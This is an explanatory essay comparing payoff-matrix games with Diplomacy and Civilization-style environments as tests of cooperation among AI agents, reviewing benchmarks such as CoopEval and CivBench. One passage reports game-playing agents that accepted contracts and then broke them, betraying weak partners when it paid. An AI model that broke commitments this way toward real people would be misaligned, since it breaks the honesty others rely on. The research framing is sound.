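# Can simplified board games stand in for real social dilemmas?

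## Social dilemmas and the games used to study them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, or fears exploitation if it does not, yet all do better if all cooperate. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples from politics. Any one country adds little to climate change, so each has a reason not to cut its emissions and to hope that the others will, but if every country does this, the warming continues. Two neighbouring states may both prefer peace and still arm because each worries about the other. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long studied social dilemmas through games, which are artificial situations with fixed rules and a numerical reward for each player.

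AI researchers have adopted the same method, putting AI agents into a game and recording whether they cooperate. An agent may be a language model that plays from written instructions or a small neural network trained by trial and error. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022) describes the closed world of a board game as a sandbox for studying interaction and communication. Researchers disagree about which game to use. Some use a game defined by a table of four outcomes, some use Diplomacy (a board game of alliances and broken promises) or environments modelled on the video game Civilization, and some design small board games for the purpose.

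### The four payoffs

In the smallest model two players each choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to act selfishly. A payoff matrix is the table of each player's reward for every combination of choices. If the two players are in the same position, four numbers fill it:

- R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate
- P, the punishment each gets when both defect
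- T, the temptation, which goes to a player who defects against a cooperator
- S, the "sucker" payoff, which goes to that cooperator

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a standard set of conditions under which the four numbers make a social dilemma:

- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation by a defector.
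- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or suffering exploitation.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both: a player has some reason to defect.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, use this matrix, with the row player's reward first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
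| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here R = 2, P = 1, T = 3 and S = 0. The conditions hold because 2 > 1, 2 > 0 and 2 × 2 > 3 + 0. The game has both greed, since 3 > 2, and fear, since 1 > 0, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

The condition 2R > T + S makes cooperating every round better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 5, players who took turns would average 2.5 a round, more than the 2 they get from cooperating every time, so cooperation would no longer be the best joint plan.

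Baumann measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and either can occur without the other. The table compares the matrix above with two classic games, whose payoffs come from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R | P | T | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one defects, one cooperates |
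| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection goes from 2 points to 3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since switching to cooperation drops a player from 1 point to 0. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 2 points between them, when they could have had 4 by cooperating.

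In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and a player defects only because it doubts its partner. Reassurance might be enough to remove that doubt, but it does not stop a player from defecting out of greed. A game meant to represent a particular conflict therefore has to give its players the same motive for defecting as the people in that conflict have, and calling both "social dilemmas" does not establish that.

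Social dilemmas are general-sum games, meaning that the players' total payoff can vary, so they can all gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss. A two-player game like those above cannot be a dilemma if its total is fixed, because mutual cooperation pays 2R in total and mutual defection pays 2P, so R would have to equal P. With more players, a fixed total still leaves room for alliances, since two players can gain at the expense of a third. Standard Diplomacy is such a game, because its players' expected utilities have a constant sum, according to *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a paper that proposes a different scoring. Much of the literature uses the wider term "mixed-motive". *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, applies it to any game whose players have partly shared and partly conflicting goals.

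### From one choice to a course of conduct

A country cooperates or defects through decades of decisions, such as approving power stations, missing a target or asking for an extension, while watching what its neighbours do. Leibo and colleagues list five features of real dilemmas that a payoff matrix leaves out. Real dilemmas extend over time. "Cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, which are rules linking what an agent observes to what it does, rather than single acts. Cooperation comes in degrees. Each party can partly see what the other is starting to do before committing itself. Each has only partial information about the world and about the others.

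Their alternative is the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma that players work through over many steps, so that cooperating or defecting is a course of conduct. The definition begins with a Markov game, which consists of a set of possible states, the actions open to each player, a rule that gives the next state (possibly with some chance in it), and a reward for each player at every step. If a player receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its long-run payoff is the expected value of

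r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The researcher then names two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. R becomes the long-run payoff to each player when both follow a cooperative policy, and P, T and S follow in the same way. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one state, these four totals satisfy the same conditions as before. Researchers can estimate the totals by letting the policies play each other, as in *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), whose small "Civilization Game" came out as a Stag Hunt.

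Researchers have to use judgement to sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones. In Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples that grow back, and either can fire a beam that removes the other for a while after two hits. Firing earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. Defection here means firing often, which is a matter of degree, so the researcher picks two thresholds. A policy that fires less than the lower threshold counts as cooperative, one that fires more than the upper threshold counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither. A matrix game doesn't need thresholds because its author has already labelled the choices.

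### Five sizes of game

The environments in this field run roughly from small to large as follows.

- A payoff matrix in its simplest form has two players, two choices each and four possible outcomes.
- A grid world such as Gathering puts the players on a map of squares, where each takes one of eight elementary actions (step, turn, fire, stand still) at each of 1,000 steps and sees only part of the map.
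- A small board game such as the one that O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, adapted from Risk has four players who negotiate in private and fight over 12 territories, each with a secret objective.
- Diplomacy has seven players who order all their armies and fleets at once and may break any agreement, which gives it, as DeepMind puts it, simple rules and an "immense action space".
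- Civilization has players found cities, develop technologies, trade and make war, and McInroe (2025), in *Terra Nova*, built an environment inspired by its fifth edition so that hidden information, enormous action spaces and the problem of tracing a result back to the action that caused it would all arise together.

The order is only rough. One game that O'Neill and colleagues describe ended on turn 17, while Gathering lasts 1,000 steps, but each turn involved bargaining in open-ended language, which Gathering lacks.

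### The two-sided objection

A common complaint is that the games at both ends of this list are unsuitable. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Researchers can learn from a game whether agents cooperate only if they can run it often, analyse it and explain what the agents did.
2. Diplomacy and Civilization are too complex for that.
3. Researchers can learn about real conflicts between private and common interest only from a game that has the features on which those conflicts turn.
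4. Payoff matrices are too simple to have them.

It follows that neither kind of game is an adequate test of cooperation in real social dilemmas.

The argument combines points from several sources and should not be attributed to any one author. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, come close to making it, but they are writing about experiments on people. Their example of too much complexity is the staged experiment of early social psychology, with actors, sets and scripts, which took great effort for each data point and which other laboratories found hard to replicate. They also argue that matrix games, though successful, are too simple to capture the spatial, temporal and cognitive aspects of social behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues make a similar pair of complaints about games for language models. They say that many existing environments are too short for alliances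 to develop, while Diplomacy rewards raw strategic planning more than coordination between agents. They do not discuss Civilization or matrix games there. The criticism that matrix games leave out time and space appears on its own in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), which turns the Stag Hunt into a grid world.

People who make this objection usually also want to conclude that a medium-sized game will do better. The four premises do not support that conclusion without a fifth, that some game is both simple enough to solve and rich enough to resemble a real dilemma. A medium-sized game could just as well be too intricate to solve and too artificial to resemble one. The four premises also do not rule out using several games, each for the question it suits.

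Whether Diplomacy is too complex depends partly on how capable the agents are and how much a game costs to run, and both change over time. A matrix game with one move, however, has no past or future no matter how good the player is. Researchers can repeat it, which gives the players a history, but every round is still one choice between ready-made options.

### What "stand in for" can mean

Fidelity is how closely a game matches the real situation in the respects that matter to the question asked. Adding detail increases fidelity only if the detail matters to that question. Leibo and colleagues, who argue for richer games, concede that "greater verisimilitude is not automatically virtuous", and that when two models lead to the same conclusions, the simpler one is better. The respects that matter depend on which of three claims a researcher makes about the game.

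The most modest claim is that the game has the same incentive structure as the real situation, meaning that its payoffs meet the same conditions, with the same mix of greed and fear. If two states arm only because each fears the other, a Stag Hunt matrix has this kind of fidelity, but a prisoner's dilemma does not because it also includes greed.

A researcher may instead claim that the game produces the same kinds of behaviour. Hertz and colleagues cite studies of long-lasting fisheries whose rules mostly govern where, when and how people may fish, rather than how much they may catch. A grid world with separate fishing grounds can represent a rule of that sort, but a matrix that offers "take a little" and "take a lot" cannot, even if its payoffs are exactly right.

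The most ambitious claim is that results in the game predict behavior elsewhere, for instance that the agent that cooperates more in the game will also cooperate more in a real negotiation. This is a claim about external validity, the extent to which a test's results hold outside the test.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A matrix game can match the incentives of a real dilemma but leave out nearly all the behaviour. A large strategy game can involve many treaties and threats but fail to match the incentives, because its scoring lets only one player win. A game that matched both might still predict badly if agents treat betrayal as fair play in a game but not when the stakes are real. A game might also predict behaviour without much resembling the real situation, as a questionnaire can. Inspecting the rules cannot show whether a game predicts real behaviour,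 so researchers have to compare what agents do in both settings.

### Three parts of tractability

A game is tractable to the extent that researchers can solve it mathematically, run it often enough for sound statistics, and count on the agents under test to play it competently. A game can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

Hertz and colleagues say that grid worlds are too complex for formal mathematical analysis, yet their experimental conditions are easy to control and repeat. The computing power they need depends on the agent. Leibo and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is tiny by current standards. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built *Fig*, a system that creates game scenarios to draw out particular behaviours from language models. They assembled 135 text games and left out visual environments such as Melting Pot, a suite of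 grid worlds. They judged that visual environments use up too much of an agent's limit on tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes) and add value only for real-time simultaneous behaviour, which they were not studying.

A researcher needs close to 400 games with each agent to tell one that cooperates in 50% of its games from one that cooperates in 60%, assuming the standard 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games in all, which few would attempt with people playing full-length Diplomacy. But only 82 of those games had a human player, which limits comparisons between humans and models. Humans accepted a deal without a counteroffer in 56.3% of cases, and a mixed pool of six language models did so in 67.6%. The researchers present this difference as a finding in their abstract, though its p-value of 0.057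 narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

Their game also shows why competence needs a separate check. Over the same 82 starting positions, humans won 41.5% of games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, a difference well within chance, so the strongest model was evidently competent. The pool of models as a whole won 22.0%. When a weaker model fails to keep an alliance together, it may have chosen not to cooperate, or it may simply have played badly. The difficulty of telling these apart is called the competence confound. It becomes more serious as a game gets harder, and it underlies O'Neill and colleagues' complaint about Diplomacy.

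Explainability is how far an observer can correctly say why an agent acted as it did, and a small game does not guarantee it. In a prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are both reasons to defect, so a single defection cannot reveal which one motivated the player. A longer game with conversation gives an observer more evidence, but also more possible causes to sort through. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) tests its explanation methods on Diplomacy without negotiation and on a three-player game in which players can say anything to one another but the strategy is deliberately simple, to keep confounding factors few.

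## The case for very small games

A researcher can solve a very small game on paper before any agent plays it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cares only about its own points should defect, so any cooperation departs from the prediction and needs an explanation.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had language models bid for shares of a fixed resource, which was divided in proportion to their bids. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. In a ten-round version, the agents lowered their bids together and ended near the best joint outcome.

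The researchers conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum. But the ten-round prompt also included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advice to bid below the equilibrium and punish an opponent who took advantage. A plainer multi-round prompt only made the agents slow to change their actions, so the advice may have produced much of the cooperation. A reader can spot this because the whole experiment fits on a page.

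Small games also let a researcher change one thing and keep the rest the same. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. The reward for joint cooperation was 32 points for some people, 40 for others and 48 for the rest. If the three groups cooperate at different rates, the difference in reward is the obvious cause.

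Confusion is also easier to rule out in very small games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between "project green" and "project blue", so that neither option sounds more cooperative, and quizzes the models on the rules before they play. A model that passes the quiz and then defects probably hasn't misread the payoffs. Passing a quiz would be much weaker evidence in Diplomacy, because a player can know all the rules and still play badly.

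Finally, small games take few resources to run, so one study can cover many models and games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports 51,906 trials with 25 models and 38 games. Other researchers can also repeat a small experiment when new models appear. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two models to write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, turned the strategies into programs and checked the programs before running them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the design with four newer models. When the prompt asked for aggressive strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies cooperated with each other in 41% of rounds and GPT-5.4 Mini's in under 1%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o's in the original study.

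### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers four dilemmas, all small enough to solve by hand:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the matrix shown earlier.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by one pays until both name 2, although both would earn 5 by naming 5.
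- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. The investor has only fear as a motive to defect, while the other player has greed, since keeping everything pays 20.
- **Public goods game:** three players each contribute 1 point or keep it. The contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally, so a point contributed returns only 0.5 to its owner but 1.5 to the group.

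Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. They tried every combination of models in every seat three times, except in the reputation condition, where partners have to vary. They collected over 50,000 decisions. They gave the actions neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points.

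In the unmodified games, the five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Defection was the correct answer given the instruction, so the result shows that the newer models can find the selfish optimum and will play it on request. That is weak evidence about what they would do with a vaguer goal. GPT-4o's cooperation may not have been goodwill either. In some replies it identified the better action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Poor play can apparently be mistaken for cooperation as well as for selfishness.

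### Why the mechanisms can work

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, meaning changes to the game that might make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** each player gets a new partner at random every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
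- **Mediation:** players may hand their move to a mediator, whose published rule depends on how many players have done so.
- **Contracts:** players may agree to payments between themselves that depend on what each does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The theorem behind the experiment applies to games with an equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism allows players to earn the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point, even after someone has already deviated. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. When reputation includes only a limited record of past rounds, they prove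 the result for Nash equilibrium, a weaker condition that allows threats a player would not want to carry out.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how it works. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. If δ is the chance of another round, a player that keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

A player that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At the experiment's δ of 80%, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7.

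A mediator can get the same result in one round. It cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and staying out earns at most 1. A contract can also get this result by letting each player who cooperates collect 2 points from the other. Whatever the other player does, cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

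The four mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation, because everyone defecting forever is still an equilibrium under all of them. Only an experiment can show which equilibrium the models reach.

### What the models did with them

The table below scales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Each score is a share of the available gain, not the percentage of cooperative moves. The averages are from Tewolde and colleagues, and the single-game columns show their reported payoffs converted to the same scale.

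| Mechanism | Average | Prisoner's | Traveller's | Trust | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

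Repeated play recovered 59% of the possible gain with a fixed partner but only 23% to 32% with changing partners. In the traveller's dilemma, changing partners eliminated the gain. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of changing partners, because the reputation prompts also give the model a more complicated history to process. With three runs per combination, the results for individual matches are noisy, though the averages cover many matches.

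Two of the results on reputation go against the theory. The models did worse with the fuller record, although it should help by letting a player tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. And in the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, although a higher chance should also help. Knowing the equilibrium made this anomaly visible but did not reveal its cause. Tewolde and colleagues call it counterintuitive and do not explain it.

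They also simulated a population in which better-scoring models become more common. The average rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Competition between models can therefore increase cooperation or nearly eliminate it, depending on the rules.

### A security game with two moves

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied three questions from international relations by making a different small change to the same game for each. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The agents know only how the outcomes rank, from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being passive under attack. This is the order of payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Play stops after ten periods, but the agents know only that the game has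 an unknown number of periods.

One variant adds a third agent, another reveals that there are exactly ten periods, and another lets the agents post public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games of each version, 320 in all. The last column of the table is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of how many agents attacked in each war.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Agents that attacked |
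|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 | 49.4% |
| Third agent | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 62.1% |
| Known end | 100% | 60 of 80 | 82.5% |
| Messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 25.6% |

The clearest result came from telling agents when the game would end. Claude Sonnet went from no wars in the baseline to war in all 20 games. Every version lasted ten periods, so only the agents' knowledge differed. When players know the end point, game theory predicts war by backward induction. Nothing follows period ten, so a player should attack then. That leaves no reason for restraint in period nine, and so on back to the start. Some agents wrote out this argument before attacking.

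Adding a third power to the game raised the war rate, which Chupilkin takes as support for the view that a world of several powers is less stable. Part of the increase comes from having one more agent that might start a war. The agents also behaved differently, as the share that attacked rose from 49.4% to 62.1%. The game is so small that a reader can separate the two effects with a few lines of arithmetic.

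Even in a very small game, a deviation can have more than one cause. The baseline prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify whether rewards from peaceful periods add up. An agent that expects a new reward for each peaceful period has a reason to wait, while one that applies the ranking to the whole game has a reason to strike first. GPT-5 fought in 95% of baseline games and Sonnet in none, and some of that gap may come from different interpretations of the prompt.

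Chupilkin calls the game's simplicity "both a strength and a limitation". It makes the effect of each change easy to interpret, but the game leaves out private information, shifts in military strength, alliances, domestic politics, costly signals and international institutions. He does not claim that the results show how states would behave.

Studies of small games also disagree about how models play. In Affonso's trials, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas CoopEval found near-uniform defection among its newer models. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of fixed-length games, which is hard to reconcile with Sonnet's 20 wars out of 20. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three older models rarely defected first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in CoopEval three of the six models often defected first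 in the repeated traveller's dilemma and public goods game.

Studies also disagree about how repetition affects cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), which gave models cooperative or selfish personalities, reports that repetition often lowered GPT-4o's cooperation. It measured cooperation in the final round, when the temptation to defect is strongest, whereas CoopEval averaged over all rounds, so both findings could be right. These disputes are easy to investigate because a researcher can change one model, prompt or payoff table at a time.

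### What such games leave out

Critics of small games can object first that players cannot choose their partners. In CoopEval's reputation condition, a player who meets a known cheat can only cooperate or defect, whereas a firm can take its business elsewhere. The poor results with changing partners therefore apply to random assignment, and they may not hold where players with a bad reputation lose partners.

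A payoff matrix also has no borders or neighbours, although suites such as *SocialJax* (2025) set the classic dilemmas on a map.

Players in a matrix game also cannot accumulate power. Even when the game is repeated, every round begins with the same payoffs, and a winner cannot spend its points on becoming stronger. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) follows Leibo and colleagues in treating the passage of time as the most important thing that matrices omit.

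The last objection to very small games is that every player knows the rules, while parties to a real dispute may disagree even about what is at stake. This is not a reason to prefer bigger games. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which describes training agents to play Diplomacy without messages, acknowledges that its algorithms also assume known rules and perfect information between turns.

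Defenders of small games reply that a model need only contain the cause under study. *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (2019) states that simple two-player games still capture the tension between the benefit of cooperating and the temptation to free-ride. Chupilkin needed a temptation, a series of periods and an end to test whether a known end point undermines restraint. A map would have added other reasons to attack and made the effect harder to see. A critic who thinks a missing feature matters can add that feature alone and run the game again, as Chupilkin did with messages.

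This reply works as long as adding the missing feature doesn't change how the cause operates, but sometimes it does. Repetition supports cooperation because the victim of a betrayal can retaliate. Suppose one betrayal cripples the victim, so that the betrayer goes on collecting 3 points a round. Betrayal is then worth 3/(1 − δ) and cooperation 2/(1 − δ), so betrayal is the better choice however likely another round is. Someone who had studied only the ordinary repeated game would wrongly expect a long future to protect cooperation in any conflict where the first blow is decisive. Chupilkin's baseline is closer to that kind of conflict because an attack ends the game and rules out retaliation, which may be one reason war was so common in it.

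The reply also depends on the researcher already knowing which cause to study. A two-player matrix cannot show how agents choose allies, and it cannot reveal a cause that nobody built into it. *SocialGym* (2026) includes six matrix games among its 22 but tests alliances and persuasion in other games, such as Survivor, where eliminated players vote on the winner. Simple games are also limited as tests of remedies. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) observes that researchers had mostly used simple settings to test their methods for getting learning agents to cooperate, and that nobody knew whether the methods would scale to Diplomacy.

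Language models pose a further difficulty because they have read about these games. One of CoopEval's Gemini agents, which saw only the labels A0 and A1, still identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" before working out that it should defect. Willis and colleagues disguised the game as situations such as a trade negotiation, and the models still wrote strategies taken directly from game theory. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma either because it is simple or because it is common in training data. A model may therefore defect because it remembers the textbook answer rather than because of anything in the payoff table. Researchers can switch to less familiar tables that are just as easy to solve, but a model that recognises the dilemma in a story about trade may well recognise it there too.

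## The case for Diplomacy and Civilization

In a matrix game, the researcher decides who plays with whom. Diplomacy players choose their own allies and can drop an ally when a better offer comes along. Civilization players can do the same over hundreds of turns, while they build the strength that makes them useful allies or dangerous enemies. Researchers who favour these games think a test needs such features, even if they make the game much harder to run and analyse.

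### How Diplomacy works

In Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers of 1901. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each supply centre it owns. The first power to own 18 centres wins, but the players can also agree to a draw. *No Press Diplomacy* reports that about 60% of the human games in its collection ended in draws.

In Diplomacy, players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The game has no dice, and every unit has the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. To win a fight, a player needs a second unit to support the first, and the supporting unit may belong to another player.

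*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* gives an example in which Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out of Burgundy. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. The armies are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a French army in Marseille supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, so if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont, France fails again. Italy gains no territory from the attack and may only be hoping for a favour in return, which Germany can later refuse.

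In Diplomacy, players negotiate before each turn, privately in the standard version, and their promises are not binding. Researchers often use a version without messages, called No Press, to make the game easier for their agents. Players can still signal through their orders, for instance by ordering a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw.

Coalitions also shift as the balance of power changes. When one power gets close to 18 supply centres, its former allies often join its enemies to force a draw. An agent therefore has to judge how useful an ally is now and how threatening it will be later.

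These rules give players an enormous number of choices. *No Press Diplomacy* reports that each unit has an average of 26 possible orders, so a player with three units has about 26³ = 17,576 combinations, and each additional unit multiplies that by about 26. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy* estimates from human games that players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions per turn. It estimates the size of the game tree, which contains every possible course of play, at 10⁹⁰⁰. Chess has fewer than 100 legal moves per turn and a game tree of 10¹²³.

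Nobody can solve a game as large as Diplomacy or Civilization on paper. Cooperation stands out in a one-round prisoner's dilemma because theory predicts defection, but nobody can predict as confidently what a perfectly selfish Diplomacy player would do on a given turn.

### When breaking a promise pays

DeepMind used Diplomacy to study broken agreements. Its agents were game-playing programs that proposed contracts through a fixed procedure, not in ordinary language. Agents that could make contracts and always kept them did much better than agents that couldn't communicate. But agents that accepted contracts and then broke them did even better against honest partners.

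DeepMind then added agents that punished cheats by trying to make them do worse for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the advantage of cheating. Finally, it trained a cheat over many games against these punishers, and the cheat ended up keeping more than 99.7% of its contracts. It broke one only when the immediate gain was large and the victim was too weak to retaliate, which happened occasionally, late in the game.

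An ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma could not have produced this pattern, because its payoffs never change and a player has no reason to wait until the other player is weak. In Diplomacy, the players' strength changes through ordinary play.

But the punishers' success may not last. DeepMind notes that punishing a cheat can leave the punisher worse off, which gives agents a reason to stop doing it, and that cooperation may then need further support, such as a reputation system.

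### What Civilization adds

McInroe built Terra Nova as an analogue of the full game of Civilization V. Six players each begin with one group of settlers and one band of warriors, and can see only the land around them. There are four ways to win:

- launch a spaceship, after researching the technologies and building all its parts
- capture every rival's capital
- produce enough tourism to overtake the accumulated culture of each rival
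- collect 12 votes for World Leader at a congress that meets every 30 turns

Progress toward one of these goals often slows progress toward the others. Buildings that speed up research don't directly improve a player's culture or its standing with the small neutral states whose votes it needs. A player also has to guess which goal each rival is pursuing while much of the map is hidden. In Diplomacy, every player can see the whole board and is trying to win in the same way.

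Some decisions also take much longer than others to have an effect. Improving a piece of land helps at once, a building might take 20 turns to finish, and the choice of where to put a city may not matter until hundreds of turns later. Each turn, a player makes roughly 450 kinds of choices, from where citizens work to which technology to study, and McInroe estimates that these can be combined in about 10⁷⁴⁵ ways.

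Terra Nova's map gives players a reason to trade, because each of its six regions has plenty of one resource that is rare elsewhere. Players can exchange resources, gold and promises of peace, and McInroe says those who don't trade quickly fall behind. He compared Terra Nova with six other environments and found only one, Diplomacy, in which failing to cooperate is such a serious disadvantage.

This alone does not make either game a social dilemma, since even a selfish player will make a trade that benefits both sides immediately. A dilemma arises when one side has to deliver first or rely on a promise of peace, because the other can then gain by cheating.

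### The argument against mini-games

Those who use Civilization often contrast it with mini-games, short tasks that test one skill, such as a single negotiation. In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of strategy should be "generative, competitive, and longitudinal". They mean that the situation should keep changing, the agent should face real opponents, and the game should last long enough for early decisions to have consequences. They criticize suites of mini-games for testing adaptability "without sustained competition", and other tests for reducing strategy to game-theory calculations or narrow negotiation procedures.

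Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. *CivRealm* (Qi et al., 2024) tested agents in a Civilization-style game and in mini-games taken from it. Agents trained by trial and error did reasonably well in the mini-games, but both they and agents based on language models struggled to make progress in the full game.

However, that finding is about skill, and it doesn't show that an agent willing to cooperate in a small game would stop cooperating in a large one. An agent that makes little progress in the full game also gives us little evidence about how it would treat its allies if it played well.

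McInroe also wants a large game, but his reason is that difficulties rarely come one at a time in real situations. A collection of unrelated games isn't what he calls a "comprehensive challenge environment", because an agent could learn each game separately and switch between them. He accepts that environments which isolate one difficulty are useful for targeted studies. His own is meant to measure overall progress, so it doesn't compete with a small game that tests one cause of cooperation.

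Other researchers make stronger claims about realism. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that Diplomacy, which is part of their *SPIN-Bench* set of planning and social tests, captures "a broader spectrum of realistic multi-agent behavior" because players cooperate and compete in the same session. In *Digital Player*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Unciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. They say its rules "closely mirror" the mechanisms that govern human societies, citing the need to balance economic growth, research, diplomacy and war.

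Yet agents found final victory in the full game so hard to reach that Wang and colleagues used running scores for military, population and technological strength. They also added two mini-games, one about negotiation and one about deception.

### CivBench

Chen and colleagues got useful measurements from full-length games of Civilization V. In April 2026 they published results from 307 eight-player games. They tested seven language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen-3.5.

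Chen and colleagues used models to set strategy in Vox Populi, a community-made modification of the game, and left its built-in AI to carry out the details, such as moving armies and managing cities. On each turn, a model read a written report and could choose a victory to aim for, a technology to study and a social policy to adopt. It could also adjust 34 weights, such as how much the built-in AI should value attack, expansion or gold, and set its attitude to each rival on a scale from −100 to 100.

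Each model played in two versions. One read the full report, and the other read summaries of its cities, military situation and recent events. GPT-OSS-120B wrote these summaries for every model. Both versions of a model usually played in the same game, alongside other models and at least two players run entirely by the built-in AI.

### Estimating who is winning

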